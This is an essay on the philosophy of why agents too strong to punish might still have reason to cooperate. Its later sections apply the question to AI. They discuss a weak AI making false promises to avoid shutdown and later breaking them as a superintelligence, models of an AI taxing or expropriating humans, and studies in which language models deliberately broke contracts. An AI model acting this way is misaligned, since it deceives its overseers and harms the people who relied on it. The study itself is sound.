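If the baron has a reason not to drive the villagers out simply because doing so would wrong them, he keeps that reason however strong he becomes, even if he neither needs nor fears them. The first premise of the argument that an escaped agent has no reason to cooperate would then be false. Philosophers who believe in such reasons disagree about their source, and some of the proposed sources would give reasons to far fewer escaped agents than others.

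### Fair play

In "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that when people restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from everyone who has benefited. Ricciardi (2013), in *The Wild Goose Chase*, traces the article's influence on the young Rawls, who turned the idea into a principle of fairness. This principle requires a person to do his part in an institution if it is just and he has willingly accepted its benefits.

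*Hart on Natural Rights*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, explains that people can have duties of this kind without having promised anything, because the duties restore an equal distribution of freedom. The rich farmer's neighbours gave up a day to bring in his harvest. If he stays at home when their crops ripen, he has used their free time and kept all of his own. His wealth and guards do not correct this imbalance. Hart's answer to why his neighbours' cooperation should matter to him therefore does not depend on whether he needs it to continue.

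The principle also applies to agents who hide. A man with the ring of Gyges can rob a market easily because the stallholders leave their goods on open tables. They do that because most people don't steal, so he profits from other people's restraint without showing any himself.

But the woman who grows all her own food has accepted nothing from her neighbours, so she owes them nothing under the principle of fair play. An agent that became self-sufficient after accepting help may still owe some in return. If a farmer received help at ten harvests and gave it at nine, he owes help at one more. Once he has given it, fair play gives him no further reason to cooperate.

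Rawls's principle also does little to protect people who are simply weak. The settlers owe one another restraint because they benefit from one another's restraint. But islanders who could never have taken the settlers' cattle do not benefit the settlers by leaving the cattle alone, so the principle does not require the settlers to show them restraint in return. A slave-owner does benefit from his slaves, but the principle does not apply to slavery, because slavery is not a just institution. Even if it did apply, it would be grotesque to tell him that he owes them his fair share of the work.

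### Benefits nobody asked for

Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people cannot obligate others just by benefiting them. In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day to entertain everyone. You have sometimes opened your window to listen. Nozick thinks you need not give up a day when your turn comes, since you might have preferred to have neither the entertainment nor the duty.

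A. John Simmons answered part of this objection in 1979 by distinguishing between accepting a benefit and merely receiving it. In one of his cases, a man refuses to help his neighbours dig a well and later sneaks out to draw water from it. Nobody forced the water on him, so he accepted the benefit. The rich farmer resembles this man more than Nozick's listener, because he could have sent his neighbours home. The objection is more serious for benefits that people cannot easily refuse, such as those of living in a country where others obey the law. Rawls says that nobody literally enters a society voluntarily, since each person "finds himself placed at birth in some particular position". He concludes that citizens in general have no obligation of fairness to their political institutions.

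An escaped agent can also end this kind of reason to cooperate by giving notice. If the farmer announces in the spring that he will hire labourers from now on, and turns his neighbours away when they come, he owes them nothing for the coming harvest. Because the strong can end such a reason by accepting less from others, it gives little protection to villagers with silver under their fields.

### Rawls's natural duty of justice

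Rawls therefore adds natural duties, which people have regardless of what they have accepted or agreed to. They include duties to help people in danger and not to be cruel. The natural duty of justice requires people to support just institutions that exist and apply to them, and to help set up new ones when they can do so without much sacrifice. People owe these duties to one another as equal moral persons, so nobody escapes the duties by becoming rich, strong or invisible.

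To decide which principles people have reason to accept, Rawls imagines an original position in which nobody knows his place in society or his share of natural assets such as strength and intelligence. Suppose someone there proposes that everybody except those whom nobody can punish must respect other people's property. Under this rule, the baron could have the silver and the villagers would lose their homes. Someone who might turn out to be a villager would have good reason to refuse it.

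Oesterheld's agents lose their reason to spare the weak once they learn that they are the strongest. The ignorance in the original position is imagined, so the baron's knowledge of exactly how strong he is makes no difference.

For the same reason, it is unclear why the baron should care what he would have chosen there. Ronald Dworkin pointed out in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract, so nobody can hold the baron to an agreement he never made. Rawls can reply that he uses the imaginary choice only to work out what is fair, by leaving out facts that should not affect the choice. The baron may agree that the result is fair and still ask what reason he has to be fair.

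In Himmelmann and Louden's collection, Peter Schaber argues that this last question makes no sense. He thinks that whatever justifies a moral principle is also the reason to follow it, so people who accept the justification cannot sensibly ask whether they have reason to follow the principle. Schaber seems right about people who fully accept the justification. But the baron may accept only that people would choose these rules if they did not know who they were. He would then still need a reason to judge his conduct from a point of view that ignores his power.

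### Scanlon on what others could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon tries to supply that reason in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles allowing it could be reasonably rejected by someone looking for principles that everyone could live by. The villagers could reasonably reject a principle that let the strong evict people whenever silver was found, because losing a home and a livelihood is far worse than forgoing a mine. The baron's soldiers do not affect this comparison, which concerns only what each side would lose under different principles.

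Scanlon uses an example to distinguish what is reasonable from what is prudent. The people of a county are negotiating over water rights. One landowner already controls most of the water and, like an agent who has escaped the circumstances of justice, does not need anyone's cooperation. He would probably give water to anyone who desperately needed it, but he is irritable and hates having his position questioned. It might be foolish for his neighbours to demand a guaranteed minimum supply, since he may lose his temper and leave them worse off. Scanlon thinks the demand would still be perfectly reasonable.

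This account also covers promises. According to Scanlon, someone who deliberately assures another person that he will do something, knowing that she wants the assurance, must normally do it unless she releases him. People have good reason to want assurances they can rely on, and keeping one's word is usually not so burdensome that anyone could reasonably reject the requirement. The traveller who has reached home therefore owes the driver her money. The traveller who got his ride from a trusting old man also owes the old man his money, although Gauthier's test seemed to release the traveller from paying. The old man's claim depends on the assurance he received, not on whether he could detect a false one.

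Critics object that the theory is circular, because the villagers' complaint seems reasonable only to someone who already thinks it wrong to evict them. Scanlon can answer that the villagers are complaining about losing their homes, which is bad for them whether or not anyone has wronged them. Comparing the losses still requires judgment, and people may disagree about it, but it need not assume that evicting the villagers is wrong.

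It is harder to explain why the baron should want to be able to justify himself to the villagers. Scanlon says that living with others on terms they could not reasonably reject is a valuable relationship, a little like friendship, and that people have reason to want it for its own sake. In *Reconciling Our Aims*, Gibbard (2008) also asks how people might live together on such terms, but he stresses what they lose by working at cross purposes. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he then develops the idea toward utilitarianism, which Scanlon rejects. If the gains from cooperation were the only reason to look for shared terms, a self-sufficient agent would have none. Scanlon's reason does not depend on those gains, but the second baron, who sleeps soundly after an eviction, will say he has no interest in the relationship either, and Scanlon has to reply that the baron still has reason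 to be interested.

### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard (1992) tries to show that something the baron cannot help doing already commits him to valuing the villagers. Like Kant, she begins with how people decide what to do. Other animals act on their desires, but people can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. To answer, they need a principle, and they find one in what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which they value themselves. Someone may think of herself as a friend, a citizen or a member of a religion. An egoist thinks of herself as the steward of her own interests.

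Korsgaard illustrates this with a lawyer who follows Hume and has the chance to commit a secret injustice that would be useful in every way. The lawyer notices that she disapproves of injustice only because it usually does harm, and decides that her disapproval is no reason to hold back this time. Korsgaard replies that the lawyer's desire to do what is useful is also an inclination, so she can ask whether it gives her a reason either. The defender of the first premise makes the same jump as the lawyer when he assumes that need and fear obviously give people reasons and nothing else does.

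Korsgaard argues that everyone who keeps asking such questions will find that they must value their own humanity. A woman may value her work because she is a doctor, but being a doctor matters only because human beings need some conception of themselves like this to act. If she takes any of her reasons seriously, she has to value the human nature that makes her need them. Korsgaard concludes that "you must endorse your own humanity if you are to act at all".

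Korsgaard also explains why power should make no difference to obligation. Hobbes, as she reads him, held that the law obliges people only if the sovereign is able to punish them. This implies that anyone who breaks the law and gets away with it has done nothing wrong, because the sovereign turned out to be unable to punish him. Korsgaard traces obligation instead to the authority that people's reflective judgment has over their own conduct. People often disobey that judgment, so its power isn't irresistible, but they still think they ought to have obeyed it and feel guilt or regret. A man too powerful for anyone else to resist is still under the authority of his own judgment.

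### Whether reasons are private

The baron may grant all this and reply that so far he has learned only to value himself. Consistency requires him to admit that the villagers' humanity gives them reasons, just as his gives him reasons, but it does not follow that their humanity gives him any. Two opponents can each recognize that the other has reason to win and still remain opponents. Korsgaard accepts this objection to earlier arguments of the same kind, and adds that consistency would at best give the baron a duty to himself, not to the villagers.

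Korsgaard replies that reasons are not private in the first place. She borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that nobody could have a language that no one else could, even in principle, understand. If a word referred to a sensation that only I could identify, any use that seemed right to me would be right. I could never use the word wrongly, so it would mean nothing. Korsgaard thinks that a reason, like a meaning, must be something a person can get wrong, and must be able to bind others as it binds him. She finds support in ordinary life. If someone calls your name and you walk on, you are ignoring that person, and you will probably feel that you owe them an excuse.

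In Korsgaard's main example, a man is tormenting a stranger, who asks how he would like it if someone did that to him. The man realizes that he would resent it and would think the tormentor obliged to stop. He would think so because he is a person, and since the stranger is a person too, he must conclude that he is obliged to stop. Korsgaard says he can avoid this conclusion only by hearing the stranger's words as mere noise, which nobody who knows the language can do. Hume denied justice to his weak creatures because they could not make us feel the effects of their resentment, but on Korsgaard's account they need only make us understand it. She extends the argument to other animals, whose cries, she says, are not mere noise either.

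A chess player, though, understands why her opponent wants to take her queen, and she has no reason to help. People can understand a reason without sharing it. Korsgaard's other example, a teacher and a student who settle on a time to meet, shows that people can reason together, but not that they must. In a footnote, she says that the needs of others are strictly speaking only candidates for being reasons, which we automatically consider. The baron could consider the villagers' need for their fields and reject it. He might also send overseers to evict them and never hear what they say.

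David Sussman, in Himmelmann and Louden's collection, worries instead that an agent with only such impersonal reasons would have no character he could recognize as his own. Others ask why anyone should care about being an agent in Korsgaard's sense. David Enoch made this objection famous with the "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the features that define agency. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. That seems a fair answer in the baron's case, since he is plainly acting when he gives orders to his overseers. He could better defend himself by claiming that his reasons are his own.

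### Humane concern

A baron who is unmoved by these arguments might still feel sorry for the villagers. Hume relied on such feelings when he said that we would owe gentle usage to creatures who could not resist us. Like remorse, pity is more than a discomfort that a drug could cure. Korsgaard quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson's observation that if we only wanted to end the pain, we would run away or shut our eyes, which we seldom do. On her view, pity is painful because it is a perception of someone else's pain, and so of a reason to do something about it. A child's hunger gives the baron a reason to feed her, even if he has taken a drug to dull his pity.

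This reason doesn't depend on what the child can contribute, so it also covers infants, animals and people too sick to work, who are hard to include in theories of mutual advantage. A baron who felt this reason strongly enough would not evict two hundred people for silver, even if he had promised them nothing.

Concern for people's welfare gives much weaker support for keeping agreements. The traveller promised to deliver a dying stranger's savings, but if the stranger's sister knows nothing of the money and is comfortably off, while a family on the next street is hungry, this concern favours giving the money to the family. Hume's honest man who restores a fortune to a miser would also do more good by keeping it from him. Humane people do have a reason to keep promises that others have relied on. Villagers who planted vines because the baron promised not to raise their taxes will suffer more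 from an increase than villagers who expected one. But this reason is only as strong as the suffering that breaking the promise would cause, and many broken promises cause very little.

Kindness also leaves the decisions to the strong, as it would for Hume's weak creatures. Scanlon's landowner would give a thirsty neighbour water, but the neighbour would have to ask every time. A kind baron might decide that the villagers would be healthier in a town and move them there at his own expense. If he had promised them their fields, they could refuse to go, and his good intentions would not override their refusal. Someone who thinks that their refusal should settle the matter is treating the promise as a claim that the baron has to respect even when he could do more good by ignoring it.

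### Williams on internal reasons

All these replies have trouble with an agent who cares about none of the things they mention. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), Bernard Williams argued that such an agent lacks the reasons those replies give. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from his existing motives could lead him to conclude that he should do it. Williams called such reasons internal. He doubted that there are any external reasons, which a person would have whatever his motives were.

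On this theory, wanting something does not always give a person a reason to pursue it. Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix petrol with his tonic because he thinks the petrol is gin. The man has no reason to drink the mixture, since his wish to drink it depends on a false belief. Deliberation can also change what a person wants, for instance when he imagines vividly what an action would be like, but it has to start from motivations he already has. In another of Williams's examples, taken from a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family tell him that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and clear thinking would not make him want to join. Williams thinks the family's claim is false, though they may be sincere.

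Williams's main argument is that a reason must be able to explain why someone acts on it. The family's tradition could explain Owen's enlisting only if he came to be moved by it. If this happened because he reasoned correctly from what he already cared about, the reason was already internal. If it happened in some other way, perhaps because his family wore him down, it is hard to see why we should say he had discovered a reason. In later work, Williams discussed a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. We can call him ungrateful, selfish or brutal, but if nothing in him could lead him to be kinder, it is not true that he has a reason to be.

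Williams's theory, like the view Foot held in 1972, does not support the first premise, because love, loyalty and a dislike of cheating can survive an escape from the circumstances of justice. The baron who would lie awake after evicting the villagers has a reason to spare them, and a baron who would be shocked if he let himself picture the eviction may have one too. But on this theory, a baron whom nothing could move to spare them has no such reason.

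### The ideally coherent Caligula

In *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), which discusses Korsgaard's lectures, Allan Gibbard imagines an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the cruel Roman emperor, who aims only to make others suffer as much as possible. This Caligula makes no mistakes about the facts, his aims do not conflict, and he has thought everything through. If he is possible, coherence alone does not lead to morality. An escaped agent can pose the same problem without being nearly so strange. The baron doesn't have to want the villagers to suffer, only to want the silver and have no other feelings about the matter.

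Korsgaard would say that even Caligula must value his own humanity and so, because reasons are public, everyone else's. Sharon Street disagrees, because she thinks that what a person has reason to do follows from his own values together with the facts, and that valuing as such has no moral content. She therefore accepts that a coherent Caligula would have most reason to torture people. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* objects that such a view is a form of relativism and leaves people less room to be wrong about their reasons than it first appears. On Street's view, Caligula can be wrong about whom a torture will hurt most, but not in wanting to hurt people.

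*Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post on the debate, lists some of Street's replies. One is that hardly any real person could meet the conditions, because people's values are full of conflicts. The historical Caligula presumably wanted admiration and company as well as victims, and might have had reasons to stop that he never noticed. Street also thinks that if we imagined the coherent version in full detail, he would seem so alien that we would be less shocked by his having such reasons. She adds that his reasons are not ours, so the rest of us can still have excellent reasons to lock him up.

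That last reply is reassuring only while Caligula can be locked up. Once he is too powerful for that, others may have good reason to resist him but no means of doing so, and a great deal depends on whether he himself has any reason to stop. The point about conflicting values helps more, because it applies to most powerful people who have ever lived. It may not apply to a trading company that has a single aim and replaces any manager who has scruples.

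In *Constructivism in Ethics and the Problem of Attachment and Loss* (2016), Street looks for an objective ethics that would not require mysterious moral facts. She starts from the fact that each of us will eventually lose everyone and everything we love, and sketches a partly Buddhist view in response. Someone who has escaped other people's power can still suffer such losses. The baron's castle keeps out armies, but his children can still fall ill and he will still grow old. If facing these losses well required him to care about others, he would have a reason to care however strong he was. But he might face them badly. Street mentions forgetfulness, denial and numbness as ways people cope, and a rich man can also buy distractions.

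### Reasons that do not depend on motives

Those who believe in external reasons think that Williams and Street have misdescribed the coherent Caligula, because his victims' pain is a reason for him to stop that he fails to see. Derek Parfit defended this view at length in *On What Matters* (2011). He argued that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, even someone who, after careful thought, has no desire to avoid it. Williams's theory implies that this person has no reason to take a painless step that would spare him the agony, which Parfit found incredible. If a person's own agony gives him reasons whatever he wants, then some reasons are external, and the question is why other people's agony should be different.

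Street replies that if there were truths about reasons independent of anyone's values, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if we knew them. Coherent people could value almost anything, including counting blades of grass or clasping their hands, and each would be as confident as we are. Believing that our values are the true ones would be like believing that we hold the winning ticket in an enormous lottery. *Moral Lottery* (2011) objects that we give every lottery ticket the same odds because we know how the draw works, but nothing similar requires us to treat cruelty and kindness as equally likely to be worthwhile. Caligula may be one of those who cannot recognize what matters.

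This defence relies on moral convictions that Caligula does not share, so it would not persuade him. It can still be reasonable, since people who reject a conspiracy theory also rely on evidence that its believers dismiss. But for most facts there is some account of how the evidence reaches us, and a man who cannot hear that two notes differ can check them with a machine. Believers in external reasons have found it difficult to give such an account, and they have no similar way to check whether a reason exists.

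### Having a reason and being open to argument

The baron may have a reason to spare the villagers even though no argument would make him do it. Suppose a smoker very much wants to live to see his grandchildren but covers his ears whenever his doctor mentions smoking. Nobody can argue him into quitting, yet he has a strong reason to quit. Williams would agree, because sound deliberation from the man's own wishes would lead him to quit. Every theory has to allow that people can have reasons they will never accept. Believers in external reasons go further and say that someone may have a reason he would not discover even by deliberating perfectly from his present motives.

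Williams thought that telling such a person he has a reason is often a bluff, an attempt to shame him with an empty claim. That may fairly describe what Owen Wingrave's family were doing, but it does not fit a baron who has not yet made up his mind. He wants to know whether the villagers' homes matter more than the silver. A report on his own motives would not help him, since he is trying to decide which of them to follow. But even proof that he has a decisive reason would not protect the villagers if he ignored it.

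The dispute also makes the first premise harder to defend. A defender who agrees with Williams must accept that need and fear have no special standing. They give the baron reasons only because he cares about his own future, and concern for the villagers would also give him a reason if he felt it. A defender who says instead that a person's needs give him reasons whether or not he cares about them believes in external reasons. He then has to explain why the baron's broken leg would give the baron a reason to send for a doctor even if he didn't care about it, while a villager's broken leg never could.

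## Promises an artificial agent makes while weak and owes once strong

The baron who was once a fugitive promised the villagers their fields while they could still have handed him over. Some writers on artificial intelligence think people may have to decide whether to trust a similar promise from a machine. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a young AI that cares nothing for what humans want, at a stage when humans can still shut it down. The AI promises that if humans let it grow into a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, it will spend a significant share of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans should refuse, because the AI would not keep its word.

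Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons. The AI probably won't value promise-keeping for its own sake, and once it is a superintelligence nobody can punish it, so it would only lose resources by keeping its word. The second reason is in effect that the AI will have escaped the circumstances of justice. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an agent could keep promises because it cared about keeping them, but they predict that this one would not care. Glaucon's story, by contrast, suggests that only need and fear ever make anyone cooperate.

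### Whether an artificial agent would have a sense of honour

Yudkowsky and Soares explain human honour as an evolutionary shortcut. A good reputation helps people who will deal with one another again, but its rewards come late, and natural selection could not easily produce people who kept promises only when their reputation was at stake. A general dislike of lying and cheating was easier to evolve, and it also restrains people when cheating would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that gradient descent, which trains AI systems by making many small adjustments to reduce their errors, would produce the same shortcut. They add that human honour often fails when one side becomes much stronger. European powers broke treaties with Native American peoples once those peoples could no longer resist, although some colonists mostly kept theirs.

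This account shows that an agent can be intelligent without being honourable, but it gives less support to the prediction that a trained AI would lack honour, since developers can reward a system directly for keeping its word. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals for this reason. They expect the disposition to fail in a superintelligence, which they compare to an adult who does not feel bound by promises he made at age four. But the superintelligence is more like the traveller who has reached home, because it would exist only because humans had kept their side of the bargain, whereas a child can grow up without anyone trusting his promises.

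The young AI might also sincerely promise something it cannot deliver. *Empty Commitments* (2026) deals with a more ordinary form of this problem in language models, which may promise things their setup does not let them do. For example, a chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations might promise to check on a customer's order next week. An AI that promises what its much more capable successor will do may have just as little control over the result.

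### Promises the other party can check

A promise can be worth keeping even without the threat of punishment. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a laboratory that knows a reckless competitor is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the laboratory's own AI. Both sides would gain if the laboratory released its AI and the AI then kept its promises. The AI might even be able to bind itself to keep them, but humans could not tell an AI that had done so from one that was lying or mistaken about what it would later do.

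Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on an AI's promise to buying a used car. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. Buying makes sense only if the chance that the car works is above 80%, and the salesman's assurances don't raise that chance if dishonest salesmen give the same ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think a realistic AI would resemble a salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else.

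Agents that can inspect each other fully do not have this problem. In 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied programs that play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It says that whenever a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself. The FairBots can prove that if there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. By the theorem, they can therefore prove that both cooperate, so they do, even if their code is in different languages. A related program, PrudentBot, also cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it, but defects against some that it can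 exploit safely.

FairBot can cooperate without the threat of retaliation because its partner's choice depends on what FairBot will do. For a promise to bind a superintelligence in this way, humans would have to work out, while the AI was still weak, whether it would keep its word once strong, and release it only if it would. If they would have released it anyway, it could later conclude that its honesty had made no difference. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans are nowhere near able to make this judgment. The AI could offer humans tools for reading its mind, but they could not tell whether the tools worked.

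Humans would then be in the position of the trusting old man who drives anybody home. Functional decision theory would give the superintelligence no reason to keep its promises to them, though on Scanlon's account it would still owe them what it had promised. Yudkowsky and Soares hold people to a similar standard. They think it was wrong of some users to promise ChatGPT $2,000 for a better answer with no intention of paying, even though the program is probably not conscious, because fair dealing applies between any agents that can make deals. If, as Williams thought, an agent's reasons depend on what it cares about, it is consistent to hold both that humans should keep their word to a machine that cannot punish them and that a superintelligence would have no reason to keep its word to humans.

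Better methods of checking promises would also bring dangers, because an AI that could prove it would keep its promises could probably prove it would carry out its threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the ability to make credible commitments as dual-use, since it also helps with extortion.

### What a superintelligence could gain from restraint

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) disputes the claim that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to hold back. Thompson imagines one that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. If humans would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. Thompson then considers an AI too strong to punish.

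Rivals could still restrain a superintelligent AI. Suppose several superintelligences each control a region, and none can take another's. If one of them seizes everything people produce in its region, they will move some of their production to a region where the local AI takes less. A patient AI would therefore take only part of what they produce. Even if people have nowhere to go, a patient AI has reason to tax them instead of taking everything, as Olson's stationary bandit does.

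Let S be what the AI gets by seizing everything now, s what it gets in each later period if it does, and T what it gets in each period by taxing. The discount factor δ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the value to the AI of a unit it will receive next period, compared with a unit now. Taxing is worth T/(1 − δ) in total and seizing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ), so taxing is at least as good when

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

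Suppose that S is 100 and T is 60. The table shows how patient the AI has to be for different values of s.

| Income per period after seizing everything | Discount factor needed for taxing |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.67 |
| 55 | 0.89 |
| 70 | More than 1, so impossible |

Thompson thinks a superintelligence would be very patient, because it could make backups of itself and live indefinitely. But no amount of patience protects humans in the last row, which applies if the AI could work the seized mines with machines and earn more from them than it had collected in tax. Thompson rules this out by assuming that s is less than T. He defends the value of human output by appealing to comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than humans at mining, its computing power might be worth more elsewhere, so it would do better to leave the mining to them.

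Comparative advantage does not guarantee that people's work is worth the land and energy needed to keep them alive. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks most people may keep well-paid jobs, but he accepts an exception if energy can be turned into computing power, since starving humans to run more AI could then be profitable. A patient AI may also be worse for humans, because an AI that values the distant future has more reason to spend now on machines that will replace them.

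In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one opportunity to deal with humans. They can protect themselves by producing only what they need to live, which leaves little to steal, and offering to produce more if the AI pays in advance. Suppose the trade is worth 40 to the AI at delivery, and ignoring humans is worth 30 now. The AI pays if it values a unit at delivery at no less than three-quarters of a unit now. The humans don't have to trust the AI to keep a promise, because they are the ones making it. But this requires that the game end on delivery, so the AI can't take its payment back, and that the humans be free to stop work. Thompson discusses enslavement separately and says that a patient owner would feed, educate and care for slaves as long as this increased what it could extract from them.

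None of this gives the AI a reason to keep a promise to leave humans alone. When humans are trapped, Thompson's AI never chooses fair trade, because it always gains more by taxing them. He also considers a self-sufficient AI, which would have little reason to steal but might still damage people's surroundings while pursuing its own goals. He suggests that humans could bribe it to stop, but an AI that needed nothing from them might not want anything they could offer.

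### Leverage and the terms of a bargain

Even an AI that prefers a peaceful bargain may leave people worse off than they were before it existed. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that a bargain need only give each side what it would get if negotiations failed. If the AI could take people's land and energy after negotiations failed, people might accept very little.

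In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Suppose people need 20% of the resources to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI does not care about people, a division can leave both sides better off than they would be apart only if the AI, working alone with all the resources, would produce less than 80% of what it could produce with human help. Once the AI no longer needs human help, it will accept a division that gives people more than 20% only if they could destroy more than 20% of its potential output in a conflict. As the AI becomes more capable, the same amount of damage is a smaller share of that output.

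Mohseni also uses a result from the theory of war. A side whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so the declining side may prefer to fight while it still can. Mohseni concludes that in the long run exchange cannot replace an AI's care for humans. He adds that care may not last either if versions of the AI that keep more for themselves spread faster, unless someone reliably punishes or removes those versions.

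In Mohseni's model, people's share of resources falls as the AI becomes more independent, because the AI could use those resources for its own goal. An AI with modest aims might leave people alone, just as the self-sufficient woman has no reason to rob her neighbours. His more pessimistic conclusions apply to an AI whose goals have no natural limit.

### Legal rights to own and trade

Some writers want to give AIs a stake in the law while humans can still enforce it. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum post from 2024, Matthew Barnett argues that an AI without legal rights has reason to hide its real aims, because humans might shut it down or modify it. If it could pursue its aims openly under the law, it would have much more reason to negotiate and trade. An AI that wanted paperclips and was no more capable than a human would probably do better to buy them than to steal them and risk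 being switched off.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop a similar argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They think that under present law humans and AIs are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disable or destroy the other, regardless of what the other does. If AIs could own property, make contracts and sue for damages, the two sides could make many small exchanges, and each would lose future gains by attacking. But this gives an AI a reason to cooperate only while it still needs something from humans, and Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

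In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi offers a reason to cooperate that might apply to stronger AIs too. If AIs hold property under the same law as humans, they may fear that taking human property would make their own less secure. Whether this fear is justified depends on whether owners can deny one group property rights while keeping their own secure. Settlers in North America kept secure titles to land that their governments had taken from Native American peoples in breach of treaties. AIs might likewise agree to respect one another's property and ignore everyone else's, especially if humans could not help enforce the rules.

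Barnett's critics also object that legal rights do not remove the motive to break the law. An AI with property can make more paperclips than one without, but it might make still more by also polluting, evading taxes or secretly releasing a disease that removed its human competitors. Whatever the laws are, such an AI will look for profitable ways to break them. The critics add that human laws work partly because most people, including most judges and police officers, want to follow prevailing norms. A society of agents without this desire would have to guard against its own judges and police.

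Defenders of legal rights for AIs answer that institutions already restrain largely self-interested companies and states, and that as humans become weaker they interfere less with AIs, which then have less reason to harm them. The first reply seems right for AIs that courts can control, but the second fails if humans occupy land or use energy that the AIs want. Legal rights may therefore give a weak AI good reason not to attack, and even to keep its contracts, but that reason will disappear if the AI later becomes strong enough to ignore the courts.

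### How present systems treat contracts

Although researchers cannot test a superintelligence, they can test whether present language models keep agreements they would gain by breaking. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContractSim, a simulation in which a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract that no court enforces, then carry it out over eleven weeks. The customer pays in odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers pizza, pasta and soup in even-numbered ones. In some versions, prices vary, food spoils and deliveries go missing.

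The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. To study how the models carried out contracts separately from how they negotiated them, Sajja and colleagues gave them 180 ready-made contracts and paired them with programs that followed fixed strategies. One program kept the contract until its partner broke it. Against this program, the models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer. It typically withheld the last payment after it had received all the food, which put it in the position of Hume's farmer who already has his harvest in. It averaged 366 units of value, compared with 344 for a program that kept its contracts.

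Difficulty does not explain most of these breaches. The models broke contracts at similar rates when a careful caterer's chance of fulfilling them rose from 55% to 95%. A preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning classed about 94% of breaches by customers, and 56% of those by caterers, as deliberate.

Sajja and colleagues had told the models to maximize their own gains. When the researchers also told the models not to break the contract first, or warned that they might lose future contracts with the same partner if they did, the rate of breach fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Even the program designed to comply broke its contracts in 2.8% of games as a caterer, because it was sometimes too unlucky to comply. The models' gains also fell, and as caterers they did much worse than that program. The warning about future contracts worked as a threat of sanctions would, but the instruction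 not to break the contract first contained no threat. This suggests the models were partly doing what they took their users to want, so the high rates of breach are weak evidence about what they would do under other instructions.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, found that language models often broke promises in simpler settings. They gave nine models six one-shot games in which each player announces a move, then privately chooses one. The models departed from their announcements in about 57% of cases, mostly without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. But Shi and colleagues had assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not chosen to make.

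Both studies test current systems in artificial games, where the stakes are points and the systems have no power over anyone. They show that a language model may stop keeping a bargain once it has received its benefit, but they don't show how a system would behave if it became too strong for humans to control, or whether training could make it more reliable.

### When a resolute agent would comply

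In an appendix, Sajja and colleagues prove that a self-interested agent that is resolute in McClennen's sense can have reason to plan to keep a contract even if nobody will punish a breach. Suppose that a contract is worth 5 to each side if both keep it and 0 if they make no deal. If the agent cheats, it gets 8 and its partner loses 3. The partner can see what the agent plans to do before deciding whether to accept. If the agent plans to cheat, the partner refuses and the agent gets 0. If it plans to comply, the partner accepts and the agent gets 5. A resolute agent therefore plans to comply and carries out that plan.

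The theorem requires that both sides prefer a kept contract to no deal, that the partner prefer no deal to being cheated, and that the partner know the agent's plan. A second theorem covers partners who might also cheat. Under similar conditions, a resolute agent does best to comply with those who comply and retaliate against those who don't. Parfit would say that these results show only that it is useful to be resolute, since the agent still gives up 3 by complying after its partner has accepted. If humans cannot foresee what a superintelligence will do, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, then they cannot know its plan, and the third condition fails.

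The second condition can fail as well. If the agent plans a smaller breach that gives it 7 and leaves its partner with 1, the partner will accept despite seeing the plan, and the agent does better by cheating. Sajja and colleagues conclude that smaller breaches may still require sanctions. A bargain with a superintelligence could fail in this way. Suppose the young AI promises humans half of everything it will ever control, and they can see that it will hand over only a hundredth. If a hundredth of the universe would leave them better off than shutting the AI down, they have reason to release it anyway, and the theorem gives the AI no reason to hand over the rest.
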